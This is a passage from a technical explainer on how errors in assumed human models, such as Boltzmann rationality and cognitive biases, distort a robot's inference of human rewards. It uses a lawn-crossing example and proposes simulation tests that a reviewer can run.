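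Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so a high θ favours high numbers and a low θ favours low ones. The learner sees a person choose a = 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But this person has an odd bias that makes her, when her θ is almost 0, a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny window around 1. Her true θ is almost 0, so the learner's estimate is off by nearly the full range of θ.

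For the two models to stay close, the window has to be much narrower than a billionth of the range. She would almost never choose a number inside it, so the model would pass nearly any test of average accuracy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is unlikely, but good average predictions don't show that a conclusion drawn from one record is sound. To check that, a reviewer has to examine the record, as in the removal test.

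The positive theorem states that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL]

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she meets.

The theorem assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best under the true human model, and that this reward is the true one. The first assumption rules out rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart, which is probably why the result is so much more optimistic than Skalse and Abate's theorems. The second rules out errors from a small or unlucky sample.

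The other assumption is that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again as it rises further. Realistic tasks can violate this. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

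A linear bound can also be too loose to help. Suppose the owner prefers the path by 4 units and errs on 5% of her walks, and the robot considers preferences of up to 4 units in either direction. At β = 1, 2/c is 113 and the divergence is 0.02, so the squared error is at most 2.2. With plenty of data, the robot infers a preference of 2.9 units, for a squared error of 1.1. At β = 3, 2/c is about 36,000 and the bound is about 14,500, although the squared error can't exceed 64. An overconfident model therefore increases the error and also makes the bound useless.

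Hong and colleagues tested how error in the human model affects error in the inferred reward, using three eight-by-four grids. A distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner chose among 64 possible values for the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of unintended moves, and others undervalued later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

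The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner inferred which of 32 possible positions the pad was in, using data sets of 10,000 observations. The simulated players misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game. For a more realistic test, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a network to imitate them. These people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into the learner's human model, the reward error fell without sudden jumps.

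This is good evidence that improving a human model usually improves reward inference. It is weaker evidence about a robot that has seen nine choices, because the learner had 10,000 observations and only one number to infer. It is useful for a reviewer to simulate each bias at several strengths. If a slightly stronger bias produces a very different reward, the theorem's smoothness assumption probably fails, and the designer can't rely on a roughly correct model.

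### Simulating people with known rewards

In the simulation test, the reviewer chooses the reward and the bias, generates behaviour, and sees what the robot infers. The first simulated people should behave exactly as the robot assumes. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) gives a procedure for this case. The reviewer draws a reward from the prior, simulates choices from the robot's own human model, and records where the true value ranks among samples from the posterior. Over many repetitions, all ranks should occur equally often. If they don't, the software is wrong. It may be rounding small probabilities to zero or using too few samples to represent unlikely hypotheses. But the procedure checks only the computation, so a robot with a badly overconfident human model can still pass.

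The reviewer then simulates people with biases. In each simulation, the owner wants to spare the grass, the robot starts at even odds with β = 1, and each walk has 4 units at stake. The table shows how often the lawn hypothesis still falls below 2.5% at some point during five walks.

| Simulated owner | As delivered | 10% floor | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 1.8% of walks, as β = 1 predicts | 1.8% | 0.03% | Almost never |
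| Slips on 27% of walks | 34% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Picks one route for all five walks, wrongly 5% of the time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Crosses every day out of habit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It is important to check after every walk, because the robot could drive across the lawn whenever it has lost the lawn hypothesis, even if it later recovers the hypothesis. Among owners who slip on 27% of their walks, the robot as delivered has lost the hypothesis for only 12% at the end of five walks, but it loses it at some point for 34%.

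The remedy differs by row. Losses in the second row mean that β is too high, and both methods of limiting the evidence help. In the third row, the remedy is to model the five walks as one decision or to use an η of about 0.18 or less. Modeling them as one decision would leave the lawn hypothesis at 5% after a wrong choice, so the robot would never stop asking. For the habitual owner, weakening the evidence only delays the loss until after the five walks.

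A robot that ignored all behaviour would pass this test, so the reviewer also has to measure what the robot learns. The reviewer can follow Chan and colleagues, who generated 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. They gave simulated people one of 64 possible rewards and had them act for 3, 15 or 30 steps. Some of these people were optimistic or short-sighted, some overestimated their control over chance events, and others felt losses more strongly than gains or cared mainly about the most intense moment. The learner computed the exact posterior, and the researchers measured its log loss. A learner that kept its prior over the 64 rewards would have a log loss of 6 bits.

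Wrongly assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 increased the learner's loss far more than any of the biases did when the learner knew their type and strength. The same was true in a driving simulation.

This can happen on a five-by-five grid with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the small reward because she hasn't considered the large one. A learner that assumes β = 10 concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one.

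The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Boltzmann model because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for every biased person. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β recovered much of the loss for some biases, so the high β, rather than the form of the model, probably causes part of the damage. A reviewer can separate the two effects by running the simulation with the delivered β and again with the β that best fits each simulated person. If the loss remains with the fitted β, the robot needs a different human model.

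### Leaving out the true reward

In the tests so far, the simulated people have wanted something on the robot's list of reward hypotheses. In the last test, the reviewer removes one hypothesis at a time from the list and simulates people who want what it describes.

Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses: the owner prefers the shortcut by 4 units, prefers the path by 4 units, or doesn't care. The reviewer deletes the hypothesis that she prefers the path, then simulates an owner who wants to spare the grass and takes the path five days in a row. At β = 1, each of those walks has a probability of 1.8% under the shortcut hypothesis and 50% under "doesn't care". After five walks, the odds are about 17 million to 1 that she doesn't care, so the robot drives over the grass even though she avoided it every day.

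In a failure like this, the robot becomes nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis and acts on it without asking. The earlier misfit alarms may not help, because the "doesn't care" hypothesis makes the same predictions at every β. The only clue is that someone choosing at random would take the path five times in a row in about one week out of 32.

A robot passes if it raises an alarm, asks an open question or keeps to the action that does least harm. If it does none of these, the problem is probably in the hypothesis space and the alarm, and lowering β or adding an error floor is not the right remedy. The designer could instead compare the predictions of "doesn't care" with those of a model that learns how often the owner takes each route. The designer could also forbid the robot to do anything irreversible merely because the owner seems indifferent.

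Deleting known hypotheses is still an easier test than real use, because the designer thought of them all. It measures how the robot reacts when a hypothesis is missing, but not how many hypotheses the designer failed to think of.

### Richer human models

When the simulations show that a bias, rather than an occasional slip, eliminates the true reward, the designer can model the bias. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) takes a small step in this direction by replacing the constant β with a function of the person's situation. The robot could then learn that the owner is careful around flower beds and careless near the lawn.

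Setting β by situation can still be too coarse. Horter and colleagues object that if a system lowers β for every question that tends to provoke a bias, it also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias. They therefore adjust β to the particular answer. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead models the cause, using a method meant to infer people's attentional biases from their actions. This kind of model would suit the case of the owner with her phone.

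The most detailed test on human behaviour is of Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution, which models people as choosing a whole policy at once. On all three kitchen layouts in Overcooked, the standard Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people playing the same layout, although it had data only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. The standard model did poorly partly because players often did nothing. Its predictions improved when those moments were excluded, but they were still worse than the policy model's.

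Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in these tests, and they argue that a model which can't explain behaviour under a known reward has no chance of recovering an unknown one. This suggests that, before the simulations, the reviewer can do a quick check by giving people a task with a known goal and rejecting any human model that predicts their actions no better than chance.

A model that passes that check can still be wrong elsewhere. The policy model has its own setting for how consistent people are, and the researchers' predictions were better when they assumed very consistent people. The model also assumes that a person's policy is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most earlier models share this assumption, which fails for someone who is still learning the task.

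### What behaviour cannot separate

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper objection to richer models. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward could be paired with a planner that produces this behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, under some reward the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

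Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual reply to such results, makes matters worse. Three very simple explanations fit the owner who crosses every day: she wants nothing and crosses by reflex, she is perfectly rational and values exactly what she does, or she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. An observer can construct each of these from her behaviour with a few lines of code. The explanation that she would rather spare the grass but has a habit needs extra information about what counts as a habit. And if that explanation is correct, reversing both its reward and its planner gives another that is about as simple.

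The proof depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture supported by arguments. Yet people can recognise each other's habits and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they err, and that a system needs some too.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for people who learn from experience. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but a user notices only half of the successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user for whom it succeeds 40% of the time, and no amount of watching can distinguish them. Intervening can sometimes reveal a bias. If the system makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation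 bias explains the failures away and continues. But the user who overlooks successes sees every failure, so she abandons the option too, and the test can't distinguish her from an unbiased user. Whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

For the reviewer, this means including pairs of simulated people who behave identically but want different things, such as an owner who takes a shortcut out of habit and one who prefers it. The robot can't identify both correctly, so it can only keep both hypotheses, with probabilities that someone has to justify from other evidence.

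Suppose the designer assumes that one in ten owners who want to spare the lawn crosses it every day out of habit, and that the rest follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the robot starts from even odds, the probability of the lawn hypothesis never falls below 9%, however often the owner crosses, and the robot keeps asking. If she uses the path, the robot still learns quickly that she wants to spare the grass. No error floor or fixed η allows both this quick learning and continued asking. But if the designer assumes one in a hundred, the robot stops asking after the second crossing. The reviewer can't tell from the owner's walks which figure is right, so they have to ask the designer where it came from. The designer might cite a survey of owners or records of what earlier owners said when a robot asked them.
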